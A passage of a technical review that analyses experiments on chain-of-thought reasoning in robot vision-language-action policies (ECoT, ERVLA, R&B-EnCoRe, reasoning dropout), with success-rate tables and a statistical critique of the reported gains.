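To find out which labels improve a policy, the Xiaomi team trained the same model repeatedly, each time with different fields in its chain of thought. The model, Qwen3-VL-4B, is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It wrote the chain and then a compressed sequence of action tokens. The team tested each version on VLABench and averaged the success rates over the benchmark's five tracks.

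They trained the models under three conditions. Some learned only from VLABench demonstrations. Others first trained on BridgeData V2 with the same fields. A third group had the same pre-training with reasoning dropout, which left the chain empty in half of the training examples and kept the action the same. Without reasoning, the model succeeded in 19.0% of trials when trained only on VLABench, and in 25.2% after pre-training. The table shows the change from these two figures in percentage points.

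| Fields in the chain | No pre-training | Pre-training | Pre-training with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Subtask | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Justification | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Movement text | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Point trajectory | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Movement text and justification | +5.2 | +3.0 | +3.2 |
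| Subtask, movement text and trajectory | +7.4 | +3.7 | +4.4 |
| All eight fields | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

Only the fields that describe the coming motion helped on their own. They narrow down the action when the image alone doesn't determine it. Zawalski and colleagues found a similar pattern on a real arm, where a policy that reasoned only about subtasks did worse than one that wrote the full chain of reasoning.

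High-level text may still help when combined with motion. Adding the justification to the movement text raised the gain from 4.1 to 5.2 points, and combining the movement text with the subtask and point trajectory raised it to 7.4. But the Xiaomi team did not test movement text and trajectory without the subtask, so the subtask may have contributed nothing to the larger gain. After pre-training, the chain with all three fields outperformed the full chain with and without dropout, so the other five fields helped only when the model had seen no other robot data.

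The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which would fit 500 trials per track. With that many trials, chance alone would shift each score by about two points, so the small losses from goals, plans and subtasks are hard to distinguish from no effect. Some results are also more uniform across tracks than separate trials should produce. Without pre-training, adding the goal lowers the score by exactly 1.2 points in all five tracks. After pre-training, adding the gripper position lowers it by exactly 5.6 points in all five. The paper gives no trial counts or error bars for this experiment that would help explain the uniformity.

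In another of the paper's experiments, the same model without reasoning averaged 24.4% on VLABench instead of 19.0%, and the full chain added 3.8 points instead of 8.2. That experiment compared nine vision-language models, all trained with every field and reasoning dropout, and the benefit depended strongly on the model. With reasoning, the average for Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 18.0% to 30.0%, while the average for PaliGemma-2-3B, which scores much lower on general vision-language tests, fell from 19.5% to 14.0%. This may be because a weaker model writes worse chains and then acts on them.

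### CoT contamination

In the ablation, labels for gripper positions and object boxes reduced performance the most after pre-training on BridgeData V2. The Xiaomi team call this CoT contamination, in which dense but inaccurate labels give the policy inconsistent training targets for nearly identical situations.

Suppose a cup stands still for ten frames, but the detector's box around it shifts by several pixels each time and twice includes the cup's shadow. The images are almost the same but the training targets differ, so the network can't predict them all correctly and spends part of its training fitting the detector's errors. When the robot runs, the policy generates its own uncertain coordinates before the action tokens, and any mistake in them becomes an input to the action prediction.

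The benchmark's own labels came from replaying demonstrations in the simulator, which has the position of every object. With those labels alone, the gripper field lowered performance by 0.7 points and the boxes by 1.4. After pre-training, the losses grew to 5.6 and 6.1 points, which the Xiaomi team attribute to less reliable labels on real images. Reasoning dropout, which leaves the chain empty in half of the examples, reduced these losses to 0.8 and 1.0. The policy then also has to learn to predict the action from the image and instruction, so it depends less on coordinates that may be wrong.

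Label noise does not fully explain these results. The point trajectory consists of future gripper positions, projected into the image with the same camera model as the current position. Projection errors should therefore affect both fields, yet the trajectory still helped after pre-training while the current position was very harmful. One difference is that the pipeline removes near-duplicate points from the trajectory, which makes it steadier. Another is that the policy can already see the gripper's current position, whereas the trajectory adds information about the action by describing where to go, which can make it useful despite its errors.

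Even with dropout, policies that used only the coordinate fields (gripper positions and boxes) for reasoning scored slightly below a policy with no reasoning. The Xiaomi team suggest attaching an uncertainty estimate to each label in future so that a policy can learn when to trust it. Their model, ERVLA, learns from the reasoning but can act without writing it out, partly because adding more labelled datasets did not reliably improve policies that write a chain before each action.

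### Selecting text that predicts the action

Testing fields one by one takes a lot of work. Seven fields allow 128 combinations, and the best one may change from one frame to the next. Ganai and colleagues developed R&B-EnCoRe, which chooses a combination for each training example without human judgement or a measure of task success.

They begin with a full set of labels and randomly remove fields from each chain. In their manipulation experiments, every field has a 20% chance of removal. They then train one model for two roles. In the first, it receives the image and instruction and writes the chain and the action, like an ordinary reasoning policy. In the second, it also receives the recorded action and writes a chain that explains it, as Gemini does in the ECoT pipeline. With p for the first role and q for the second, the method samples several candidate chains r from q and gives each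 one the weight

w(r) = p(r, a | o, l) / q(r | o, l, a) = p(a | o, l, r) · p(r | o, l) / q(r | o, l, a)

The factor p(a | o, l, r) is large if the chain makes the recorded action easy to predict. The remaining ratio is small if the chain is much easier to write when the action is known. The weight is therefore high for chains that the policy could have written without seeing the action and that lead to the right movement. The method samples one candidate with probability proportional to its weight and trains a new policy on the selected chains.

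If the model had learned both roles perfectly, Bayes' rule would give every candidate the same weight, p(a | o, l). Differences in weight therefore reflect what an imperfect network can do with each kind of text. Ganai and colleagues formalise this as the information benefit of a field R:

ΔI(R) = D(p_data ‖ p_without R) − D(p_data ‖ p_with R)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted actions are from the demonstrator's. The benefit is positive if chains that include R bring the predictions closer. Ganai and colleagues prove that this benefit equals the expected logarithm of the ratio of the average weight with R to the average weight without it. Helpful fields become more common in the selected data than in the random mixture, and distracting fields become less common. A field that makes no difference keeps its original frequency, so the method removes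 distracting fields more reliably than unnecessary but harmless ones.

They first applied it only to the list of visible objects, using a 1-billion-parameter policy on LIBERO-90. The success rate was 75.9% without reasoning, 76.1% with a list of every object, 77.0% with a random selection and 80.3% with the selected lists. Ganai and colleagues judged an object relevant to the task if separate plans and movement descriptions mentioned it. The share of chains that listed only relevant objects rose from 0.03% with full lists to 25% with selected ones.

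With all seven fields, the selected chains reached 79.5%, compared with 78.6% for the complete chains and 76.5% for random combinations. The policy attempted each of the 90 tasks 20 times, so the 0.9-point advantage over complete chains could be due to chance. The clearer gain is in length, which fell from 257 tokens per step to about 129.

The selection most often kept movement text, gripper positions and subtasks. It dropped many of the wordy justifications and cut the share of chains with an object list from 80% to about 20%. These results agree with the Xiaomi ablation on movement text and object boxes, but not on gripper positions. On the WidowX arm, the disagreement may be partly because the gripper field in Ganai and colleagues' published chains lists five positions, which makes it more like a point trajectory. Their LIBERO chains list only one position, so this doesn't explain the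 disagreement there.

The differences were larger on the real arm. Ganai and colleagues trained four versions of OpenVLA on BridgeData V2 and ran each on nine tasks, with 13 trials per task. None of the policies wrote reasoning while the robot ran, so the experiment tests what the labels contributed during training. The table gives the success counts corresponding to the published percentages.

| Tasks | Trials | No reasoning | All fields | Random fields | Selected fields |
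|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 39 | 24 | 35 | 29 | 35 |
| New target object | 39 | 17 | 14 | 21 | 29 |
| New scene or distracting objects | 39 | 21 | 25 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 117 | 62 | 74 | 72 | 94 |

Training on every field helped with familiar tasks but not with new target objects, where the policy did slightly worse than one trained without reasoning. Ganai and colleagues suggest that a fixed template forces the policy to attend to irrelevant parts of an unfamiliar scene. The comparison is not completely even, because the policy trained on all fields needed extra training on examples without reasoning before it could act directly, while the other two reasoning policies learned to act directly from chains with missing fields. The random version is therefore the better control. The selected version beat it by 22 successes, more than chance would be likely to produce.

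When the policies did write their chains before acting, writing only the selected fields shortened each step from more than 5 seconds to about 3. The two policies performed similarly on familiar tasks, but the policy that wrote every field had a 31% drop in success when there were distracting objects. Ganai and colleagues observed that long pauses often caused the gripper to lose an object it was carrying.

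They also applied the method outside manipulation. On navigation tasks, where a score of 100 means matching an expert's path and 0 means going straight ahead, selection raised the score from 19.6 with all fields to 39.4. For predicting a car's path, it lowered the average collision rate from 0.38% to 0.30%, compared with 0.49% without reasoning. In another navigation test, they added a deliberately useless field, a subjective description of the weather. It started in half of the chains and still appeared in about 37% after selection, less often than any other field.

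Selection also adds a training stage. For the manipulation experiments, Ganai and colleagues trained the two-role model on 64 GPUs, generated and weighted several chains per example, and then trained the final policy from scratch on the same hardware. They acknowledge that the first stage may require too much compute for larger models.

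## Real-robot comparisons of policies with and without reasoning

The most direct test of reasoning is to train two policies from the same network on the same demonstrations, teach only one to reason, and run both on a real arm. Belkhale and colleagues came close when they compared RT-H with RT-2, but RT-H generated only a short motion phrase. Later in 2024, Zawalski and colleagues ran the first such comparison with a full reasoning chain.

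### The 2024 ECoT trial

Zawalski and colleagues trained the vision-language model that OpenVLA is built on in three ways, all using BridgeData V2. The first policy, OpenVLA (Bridge), learned to output actions directly. The second, ECoT, learned to write the six fields before the action. The third learned to write only the task-level text before the action, such as the plan and subtask, without movements, gripper positions or object boxes. For comparison, they also ran Octo, which does not start from a vision-language model, and RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 trained on BridgeData V2 and ten other robot datasets.

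Each policy controlled a WidowX arm using images from a single fixed camera. Each made 314 attempts, half at a station where the camera view resembled the training data and half at a station where it did not. To save time, the ECoT policy rewrote the high-level parts of its chain only every five steps. The table gives the success rates, each with one standard error.

| Policy | Familiar camera view | Unfamiliar camera view |
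|---|---|---|
| Octo | 21% ± 3.3 | 16% ± 2.9 |
| OpenVLA (Bridge) | 44% ± 3.9 | 30% ± 3.6 |
| RT-2-X | 47% ± 4.0 | 48% ± 4.0 |
| Plan-only reasoning | 48% ± 4.0 | 48% ± 4.0 |
| ECoT | 66% ± 3.8 | 64% ± 3.9 |

For a success rate p over n trials, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the gap between two policies is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For ECoT and OpenVLA in the familiar view, that is √(3.8² + 3.9²), or about 5.4 points, so the 22-point gap is about four standard errors. The 34-point gap in the unfamiliar view is more than six. Chance almost certainly does not explain either gap. ECoT's lead over plan-only reasoning is smaller, at 18 and 16 points, but still about three standard errors.

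In their abstract, Zawalski and colleagues report a 28-point gain over OpenVLA across challenging generalisation tasks. That figure is the mean of the two gains, and it includes 90 attempts per policy at familiar tasks, where reasoning made little difference. Excluding those attempts, success rose from about 22% to 58%, a gain of 36 points.

OpenVLA dropped 14 points when moved to the unfamiliar camera view, while ECoT dropped only two. The coordinates in ECoT's chain may not explain its smaller drop, since the plan-only policy, which generated no coordinates, and RT-2-X, which generated no chain, lost nothing.

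The standard errors include only random variation between individual attempts, not variation between training runs or the effect of choosing these 14 kinds of task instead of others.

### Results by kind of task

The table shows total successes across both camera views, calculated from the percentage that Zawalski and colleagues published for each task. For the plan-only policy, these counts give a success rate of 50% in the familiar view, slightly above the published average of 48%.

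| Kind of task | Trials | OpenVLA (Bridge) | RT-2-X | Plan-only | ECoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90 | 67 | 66 | 60 | 72 |
| Spatial relations | 88 | 19 | 14 | 41 | 45 |
| New objects | 80 | 19 | 47 | 34 | 46 |
| New instructions | 56 | 12 | 23 | 19 | 40 |

On familiar tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, ECoT outperforms OpenVLA by less than one standard error. All the clear gains are on tasks unlike the training data, but different gains seem to come from different parts of the reasoning chain.

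In the spatial tasks, the robot had to put an object in the left, right or middle container, or stack the left or right object on the middle one. The plan-only policy did nearly as well as ECoT, so writing a plan was enough for most of the gain. Neither policy did very well in absolute terms. ECoT succeeded 51% of the time, and a robot that handled every object perfectly but chose positions at random would succeed about 36% of the time if the trials were spread evenly over the positions.

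The pattern reversed on new instructions, which referred to objects indirectly, as in "put the edible object in the bowl" or "pick up any object that is not yellow". ECoT succeeded in 71% of attempts, the plan-only policy in 34% and OpenVLA in 21%. On the edible-object task, ECoT succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts, and no other policy in the table succeeded more than four times. The boxes and movement phrases may have mattered much more here because a plan can name the right object without helping the policy find it in the image. The trial cannot confirm this, because the plan-only policy lacked all of those fields at once.

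On new objects, ECoT more than doubled OpenVLA's success rate but did no better than RT-2-X. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that RT-2-X benefits from its larger robot dataset and from training on web data alongside robot data. Adding reasoning labels to one dataset therefore helped about as much on new objects as using a network seven times larger and far more data.

ECoT did worse than OpenVLA on one generalisation task, putting a mushroom in a tall cup. In the familiar view, OpenVLA succeeded eight times out of ten, the plan-only policy seven times and ECoT three times. In the unfamiliar view, ECoT succeeded three times and OpenVLA twice. If the two policies were equally good, a gap as large as eight to three would still appear by chance about one time in fourteen, and the trial compares them 28 times, so one such gap is not surprising. The task may still be a real weakness for ECoT, since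 it was among those on which Zawalski and colleagues later let people correct the robot in words.

Most single-task gaps are too uncertain to show which policy is better. With ten attempts per policy, the standard error of a gap can reach 22 percentage points, so seven successes against five does not establish that one policy is better. Scores for the same policy also vary unexpectedly. ECoT put the mushroom in the correct container in 6 of 18 attempts in the familiar view and in 12 of 18 in the unfamiliar one, which ought to have been harder. A few single-task gaps are too large to attribute to this variation. When told to move the mushroom to a measuring tape or a bottle of detergent, ECoT succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts across both views, and OpenVLA succeeded in 1.

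### Variants of the ECoT policy

Zawalski and colleagues also tested three variants on 106 of these trials. All three used the layout mentioned earlier, which freezes the object boxes for several steps, and the first changed nothing else. The second continued to train on ordinary image-and-text data, with three parts robot data to one part of this. The third started from the finished OpenVLA model instead of the vision-language model. The table lists results on new instructions separately from the rest, again using counts recovered from the published percentages.

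| Policy | New instructions (28 trials) | All other tasks (78 trials) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ECoT | 22 | 51 | 69% |
| Frozen boxes | 16 | 48 | 60% |
| Frozen boxes, trained with image-and-text data | 13 | 46 | 56% |
| Frozen boxes, fine-tuned from OpenVLA | 7 | 50 | 54% |

On the same trials, OpenVLA (Bridge), the policy without reasoning, scored 29% and RT-2-X scored 46%. Every variant still did much better than OpenVLA, but the weakest variants' lead over RT-2-X could be due to chance.

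Zawalski and colleagues write that the fine-tuned policy nearly matched the original after 20,000 training steps instead of 80,000. This was true on 78 of the trials, but on new instructions, where reasoning had helped most, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in a quarter of attempts and the original in more than three quarters. This may be because OpenVLA lost some of the language knowledge these instructions require during its long training on actions. The variant trained with image-and-text data weakens this explanation, because it could still answer questions about images but did worse than the original on new instructions.

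That variant produced no measurable improvement overall, although it brought a can of Coke to a picture of Taylor Swift in all four attempts, and the original failed all four of its own. The comparison is also less clear than the table suggests, because the paper's text describes these trials as using the familiar camera view, while the table's caption gives the unfamiliar one.

### Reasoning on robots without reasoning labels

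The policy fine-tuned from OpenVLA could write reasoning chains for robots without reasoning labels. Zawalski and colleagues could not run those robots, so they used the predicted future gripper positions to estimate roughly where the arm would have gone. The policy did no better than OpenVLA in a simulated test with a Google robot in SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates real test set-ups.

They blame the simulated images for the faulty chains. That may be right, but the result has another possible cause. No training example for the Google robot contained both a chain and an action, so the policy never had to learn how a chain should affect that arm's actions. It could write a correct chain and still move as it would have without one. Correct chains on photographs therefore show that the ability to describe a scene transfers between robots, but not that the chains improve control.

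Reasoning can also help when the images are simulated. *Guide, Think, Act* (2026) removed one field of the reasoning chain at a time on SimplerEnv-Bridge, a SIMPLER benchmark built around the BridgeData setting, and every removal lowered success. Visual grounding mattered most, followed by the task breakdown and then the motion sketch.

### Later trials on real robots

Few later studies repeat the ECoT design on a real arm. The closest match is the WidowX trial by Ganai and colleagues, which used the same architecture, demonstrations and labels as ECoT. Success was about 10 points higher with training on all the reasoning fields, a difference of only 1.6 standard errors. There was no gain with new target objects, whereas in the ECoT trial successes with new objects rose from 19 to 46 of 80.

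These policies wrote nothing at run time and gained 10 points, while ECoT wrote text before each action and gained 28. The 18-point difference may not be due to that text alone, because the tasks also differ and the policy without reasoning was much stronger in this trial (53%, against 37% over both camera views in 2024), which left less room to improve.

*ThinkingVLA* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer chains on ALOHA, a robot with two arms, a head camera and a camera on each wrist. The model, which builds on π0.5, first writes a short text about the next subgoal, then generates images of what the cameras should see once the subgoal is reached, and then writes a second text about how to get there. An action expert turns all of this into movement. A vision-language model wrote the training texts after seeing both the current image and a later one from the same demonstration, so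 they rely on hindsight, as ECoT's labels do.

They trained on 50 demonstrations for each of five tasks and ran each version of the model 20 times per task. The full chain succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 69% for a version that wrote only a subtask and 67% for one that generated only the images. Removing the second text lowered the success rate by 15 points, about 2.6 standard errors. Removing the first lowered it by six points, which could be due to chance.

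Most of the difference between the full model and the subtask-only version came from two long tasks, making breakfast and assembling an equation. The full model succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts at these tasks, and the subtask-only version in 19. On the three simpler tasks, the full model succeeded in 53 of 60 attempts and the subtask-only version in 50. Every version succeeded in 90% of attempts at hanging up a cup.

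Every version used some reasoning, so these results compare more reasoning with less. The table therefore lists them with both comparisons from the ECoT trial.

| Trial and comparison | Trials per policy | Success rates | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zawalski and colleagues: none or full chain, familiar view | 157 | 44% and 66% | 22 ± 5.4 |
| Zawalski and colleagues: none or full chain, unfamiliar view | 157 | 30% and 64% | 34 ± 5.3 |
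| Zawalski and colleagues: plan only or full chain, familiar view | 157 | 48% and 66% | 18 ± 5.5 |
| Zawalski and colleagues: plan only or full chain, unfamiliar view | 157 | 48% and 64% | 16 ± 5.6 |
| Ganai and colleagues: none or all fields, nothing written at run time | 117 | 53% and 63% | 10 ± 6.4 |
| Lu and colleagues: subtask only or full chain | 100 | 69% and 85% | 16 ± 5.8 |

Replacing a bare plan with a chain of thought tied to the scene gained 16 to 18 points on two very different robots. The similar gains are encouraging but partly a coincidence, because the chains have little in common and the tasks test different things. Zawalski and colleagues tested their robot on objects and instructions it had not seen before. Lu and colleagues gave their robot demonstrations of every task, and their gain came from tasks with several steps.

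Lu and colleagues also compared their full model with π0.5, which it beat by only 10 points on each of the long tasks, or two attempts out of twenty. π0.5 succeeded in 60% of attempts at breakfast and 80% at the equation, well above the 45% and 50% of Lu and colleagues' subtask-only version. Removing the reasoning from a model designed around it can leave it weaker than a good ordinary policy, in which case the ablation overstates what reasoning adds. Pretraining on robot actions also had a larger effect in their experiments than the richer chain. Without this pretraining, success on the equation task fell by 50 points, compared with 40 when the chain was cut down to a subtask.

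*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a test closer to the opposite of Ganai and colleagues'. One trained model attempted longer tasks, such as sorting clothes by colour, with its written thinking switched on and then off. Its developers report a "sizable improvement" in a task-progress score with thinking on. This comparison isolates the effect of the text written at run time, but a model that has learned to rely on its own text may do worse without it than one that never learned to write any.

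### What the comparisons leave open

ECoT differs from OpenVLA both in what it learns and in what it does at run time, and the 2024 trial did not test these differences separately. Learning to predict boxes and gripper positions may have given ECoT better internal representations of the scene, which would help even if the robot generated no reasoning at run time. Alternatively, the written reasoning may have helped directly by giving the model useful context for predicting action tokens. If the first explanation is correct, the robot could skip the slow step of generating the reasoning.

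The claim that ECoT improves on OpenVLA without additional robot data is true of the demonstrations, but ECoT's labels add information from Gemini, an object detector and the robot's own recorded positions, none of which OpenVLA received in this form. A fairer control would have given OpenVLA the same information as a separate training task, for instance by training it to locate objects without requiring it to do so before each action. Without that control, the gain could come from better supervision more than from reasoning before acting. The real-robot trials of ERVLA, in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation*, are relevant to this question because that policy can act without writing its chain.

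The 2024 baseline, OpenVLA, is also dated. Zawalski and colleagues could fairly call it the strongest open-source VLA at the time. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) later reported success rates of 1.2% to 13.8% for OpenVLA on four kinds of task, and found that two newer policies, π0 and SpatialVLA, generally did better. When a policy fails most of its attempts, there are many mistakes for reasoning to fix, including some that a stronger policy would not make.

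How much reasoning adds to a strong policy is less clear. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) ran a controlled comparison, but only in simulation. It removed the chain from every stage of training and from run time, and kept the action decoder and the reinforcement learning stage the same. Success on LIBERO was 93.8% without the chain and 97.0% with it, and the gain was largest, at six points, on the long tasks. Because the baseline was so high, only a small gain was possible, and the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar objects or instructions. The π0.5 comparison by Lu and colleagues has the same limitation, because the robot had seen demonstrations of every task. They also describe π0.5 as a model that predicts subtasks, so their comparison has no baseline without reasoning. A current equivalent of the ECoT trial would train a policy as strong as π0.5 with and without a chain on the same data, then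 test both versions on objects and instructions that neither had seen.

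## Experiments that train on reasoning and switch it off at test time

The 2024 trial did not show whether ECoT's gain came from training on reasoning labels or from writing reasoning before each movement. Researchers can separate these effects by training a policy on the labels and then having it act without writing any reasoning. Chen and colleagues made this comparison with 121,500 attempts in simulation and 444 on a real arm.

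### Why reasoning might help

Chen and colleagues considered three explanations. One is that learning to write reasoning improves the network's representations, the internal features it computes from the image and the instruction, which it can also use to predict actions. If so, the reasoning labels matter during training, and writing out the reasoning at run time should add little.

Reasoning could also provide a learning curriculum. Once the chain contains "move left", the action is easy to predict from the words. The network can learn this easy step first, then the harder step of getting from the image to the action. Without the text, it has to learn the whole task at once and may memorise movements instead. A curriculum matters only during training, so here too the robot could run without the text.

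Their last explanation is greater expressivity, meaning that the network can compute more complicated functions. Every token passes through all the network's layers, so a policy that writes 300 tokens before acting does much more computation than one that acts directly. If this extra computation explains the benefit, meaningless filler should help as much as reasoning does.

They tested these explanations with five ways of training a policy. None of the five policies writes reasoning while the robot runs.

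| Recipe | Does the network learn to write reasoning? | Does it see reasoning when it learns to predict actions? | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes, before it learns actions | No | Better representations |
| Co-training | Yes, alongside actions | No | Better representations |
| Dropout | Yes | Yes, in most examples | Better representations |
| Scaffolding | No | Yes, in most examples | Learning curriculum |
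| Thinking tokens | No | No, only filler | Greater expressivity |

In pre-training, the network trained on reasoning alone for 100,000 steps and then on actions alone for 200,000. Co-training ran for 200,000 steps with batches twice the usual size, and the target was reasoning for half of each batch and actions for the other half. Pre-training took more steps than any other recipe, but this is unlikely to explain its results, since some of the policies did almost as well after 100,000 steps as after 200,000.

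For dropout, Chen and colleagues deleted a random number of fields from the reasoning chain in each training example, from zero to all of them. With seven fields, about one labelled example in eight has no reasoning left, which teaches the policy to act directly. To skip the reasoning at run time, they started the model's output with "ACTION:", and the model continued with the action tokens. Scaffolding works the same way, except that the training loss ignores the reasoning tokens, so the network receives them as input but isn't trained to generate them.

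The thinking-token policy receives 50 to 350 copies of a meaningless token (a space followed by a full stop), the same range as the lengths of the real reasoning chains.

### Results on LIBERO-90

The simulated policies all use MiniVLA, a 1-billion-parameter relative of OpenVLA. It predicts ten actions at a time, and the robot executes all ten before the model runs again. Chen and colleagues tested each policy on three versions of the 90 tasks. The standard version matches the training data. In the shifted version, objects can start in a region 1.2 times as wide and as high, and at least one relevant object starts in the added margin. The hardest version also adds one or two unrelated objects. Each policy made 13,500 attempts. The table gives success rates in percent, and its last column gives the change in the average success rate in percentage points.

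| Policy | Standard | Shifted | Shifted, extra objects | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 82.0 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 67.4 | |
| Full ECoT | 90.8 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 76.6 | +9.2 |
| Dropout | 89.4 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 76.4 | +9.0 |
| Pre-training | 87.1 | 67.6 | 63.9 | 72.8 | +5.4 |
| Scaffolding | 84.1 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 70.3 | +2.9 |
| Co-training | 84.2 | 63.1 | 60.5 | 69.3 | +1.9 |
| 200 thinking tokens | 79.8 | 56.8 | 54.4 | 63.7 | −3.7 |

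The average scores of full ECoT and dropout differ by 0.2 points, less than the standard error of that difference (about 0.5). Writing out the reasoning at run time therefore gave no measurable improvement on these tasks.

The weaker recipes' results suggest that dropout works because it trains the policy both to write reasoning and to predict actions from it. Co-training taught only the first skill and gained 1.9 points, while scaffolding taught only the second and gained 2.9. Dropout gained 9.0, almost twice the sum of those gains. Pre-training fits this explanation less well, because it gained 5.4 points although the network never saw reasoning and actions together.

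Chen and colleagues conclude that better representations explain most of the benefit, and they find weak support for the curriculum explanation. They find no support for the expressivity explanation, because adding 100, 200 or 300 filler tokens made the policy worse by an average of 3.8 points, even though a network with only 1 billion parameters should have had the most to gain from extra computation.

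The filler experiment does not rule out every form of the expressivity explanation. Identical filler tokens give the network more room to compute but do not store results. When a policy writes a chain, each token becomes an input to the next, so the policy can record an intermediate answer and build on it. The theoretical argument about arithmetic depends on this ability. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that filler and reasoning are not perfectly matched in this respect.

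Reasoning did not make the policies more robust to changes in the scene. Policies with and without reasoning all lost about 20 points when the objects moved. Full ECoT's lead over the policy without reasoning was 8.8 points on the standard tasks, 9.4 with the objects moved and 9.3 with extra objects. In the 2024 trial on a real arm, however, nearly all of the gain came from unfamiliar objects and instructions. LIBERO-90 has no comparable test, because every test instruction also appears in the training data.

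The standard error of each average is about 0.4 points, but it covers only the variation between attempts. Training the same network again could change its score by more than that. Ganai and colleagues, for instance, measured a gain of less than three points from complete chains on the same benchmark with a policy of the same size. Differences of one or two points between recipes, such as scaffolding and co-training, therefore deserve little weight.

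### Results on a real arm

Chen and colleagues also tested dropout and pre-training on the WidowX arm. They used OpenVLA, BridgeData V2 and the labels that Zawalski and colleagues had released, and ran each policy 111 times. The table shows success counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Tasks | Trials | No reasoning | Dropout | Pre-training | Full ECoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 30 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 27 |
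| Familiar, with easily confused objects | 14 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Target on a raised surface | 12 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Left and right | 28 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 23 |
| New objects | 27 | 5 | 11 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 111 | 56 | 67 | 77 | 86 |
| Success rate | | 50.5% | 60.4% | 69.4% | 77.5% |

The ranking differs from the one in simulation. Full ECoT beat dropout by 17 points, about 2.8 standard errors, so generating the reasoning at run time helped here. Pre-training beat dropout by only nine points, or 1.4 standard errors, which could be due to chance.

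The pre-trained policy's eight-point deficit against full ECoT is equally uncertain, and most of it comes from a single task. When told to reach for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet, the full ECoT policy succeeded in six of nine attempts and the pre-trained policy in none. On the other 102 trials, full ECoT succeeded 80 times and the pre-trained policy 77 times. The reaching task may show a real weakness, because the robot has to find an object it has never handled and a written bounding box helps with that, but nine attempts are too few to be sure.

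The pre-trained policy wrote no reasoning at test time, yet it beat the policy trained without reasoning by 19 points, or 2.9 standard errors. Dropout's gain of 10 points is only 1.5 standard errors, but Ganai and colleagues measured a similar gain in their WidowX trial for a policy that learned from all the fields and then wrote none of them. Neither of the last two gains is convincing alone, but together they make it likely that the labels help somewhat even when the robot never writes them out.

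In 2024, Zawalski and colleagues found that reasoning more than doubled success on spatial relations. In the newer left-and-right tasks, however, the policy without reasoning already succeeded in 20 of 28 attempts, and turning the reasoning text off made no difference. Chen and colleagues suspect that BridgeData V2 contains so many instructions with "left" and "right" that a policy learns them without reasoning. The 2024 tasks were also harder, since they included a choice among three containers, while the newer ones offer only two sides.

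### What remains conjecture

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between simulation and the real arm to the variety of the training data. LIBERO-90 has 90 tasks, and the plan, subtasks and object names barely change between attempts at a task, so a network can memorise them and writing them out is redundant. BridgeData V2 covers thousands of tasks, so the reasoning has to adapt to each scene and the network cannot memorise it.

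That is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. The simulator supplied exact object boxes and gripper positions, while the labels for the real arm came from detectors that make mistakes. The network used in simulation had 1 billion parameters and reasoned once every ten actions, whereas the one on the real arm had 7 billion and reasoned for every action. Any of these differences could affect how much a policy gains from writing out its reasoning.

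The dropout policies also differed between simulation and the real arm. In simulation, Chen and colleagues trained a policy with single reasoning fields deleted at random. On the real arm, they ran the ECoT policy released by Zawalski and colleagues with its reasoning turned off. That policy had learned to act without reasoning because many time steps in the released data lack reasoning labels. But those gaps were not random deletions of single fields, and a policy trained with such deletions might have done better. The finding that dropout suits narrow data and pre-training suits varied data therefore rests partly on comparing two different kinds of dropout. The real-arm comparison of dropout with full ECoT is cleaner, since both appear to use the same released network.

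Chen and colleagues also suggest why co-training did so poorly with the same data as pre-training. A co-trained network learns to reason and to map images to actions at the same time, and it may use largely separate parameters for each. By the time its reasoning features are good, its action prediction already relies on worse ones. A pre-trained network has only reasoning features when it starts learning actions, so it has to build on them. They did not look inside the networks to check this, and they leave the study of how reasoning changes learning to future work.

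*TacitVLA* (2026) describes a more tightly controlled test, in which two policies train on the same sequences and differ only in whether the action expert can attend to the reasoning tokens.

### ERVLA

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* applies the idea on a much larger scale. Its Xiaomi-led team trained a policy called ERVLA on the team's corpus of nearly a million labelled recordings. ERVLA combines Qwen3-VL-4B, the model used in the team's field ablation, with an action expert trained by flow matching.

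Training again uses reasoning dropout on half of the examples, and a marker in the input indicates whether the vision-language model should write out its reasoning. This dropout is simpler than the one Chen and colleagues used, because the chain is either complete or absent.

The designers also wanted the vision-language model to learn about movement directly. They append a row of extra inputs called action queries after the image, the instruction and the reasoning. Each query stands for one future time step. From the queries, the model predicts five candidate action chunks, and the training loss is the error of the best one:

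L = min over n of (1/TD) · ‖Â(n) − A*‖₁

Â(n) is candidate n, A* is the recorded chunk, T is the number of time steps and D is the number of values in each action. If demonstrators pass a pot on the left in some recordings and on the right in others, one candidate can learn each route, and the loss does not push the network towards a compromise that hits the pot. Another output learns to predict each candidate's error. The action expert produces the final movement, so the robot does not execute any of the candidates. The queries are meant to make the vision-language model's features more useful for acting.

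By the time the model has processed the action queries, its internal states contain a nearly finished movement that the action expert could copy. The Xiaomi team prevents this with knowledge truncation, which lets the action expert read the model's stored states for the image, the instruction and any reasoning, but not those for the action queries. The expert then has to build the movement from the states that describe the scene and the task.

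At test time, ERVLA skips the reasoning chain, and the action expert uses only the image and the instruction. The model can also write a full chain or refresh it occasionally, but the benchmark results come from runs that did not require reasoning text.

### Adding more reasoning data

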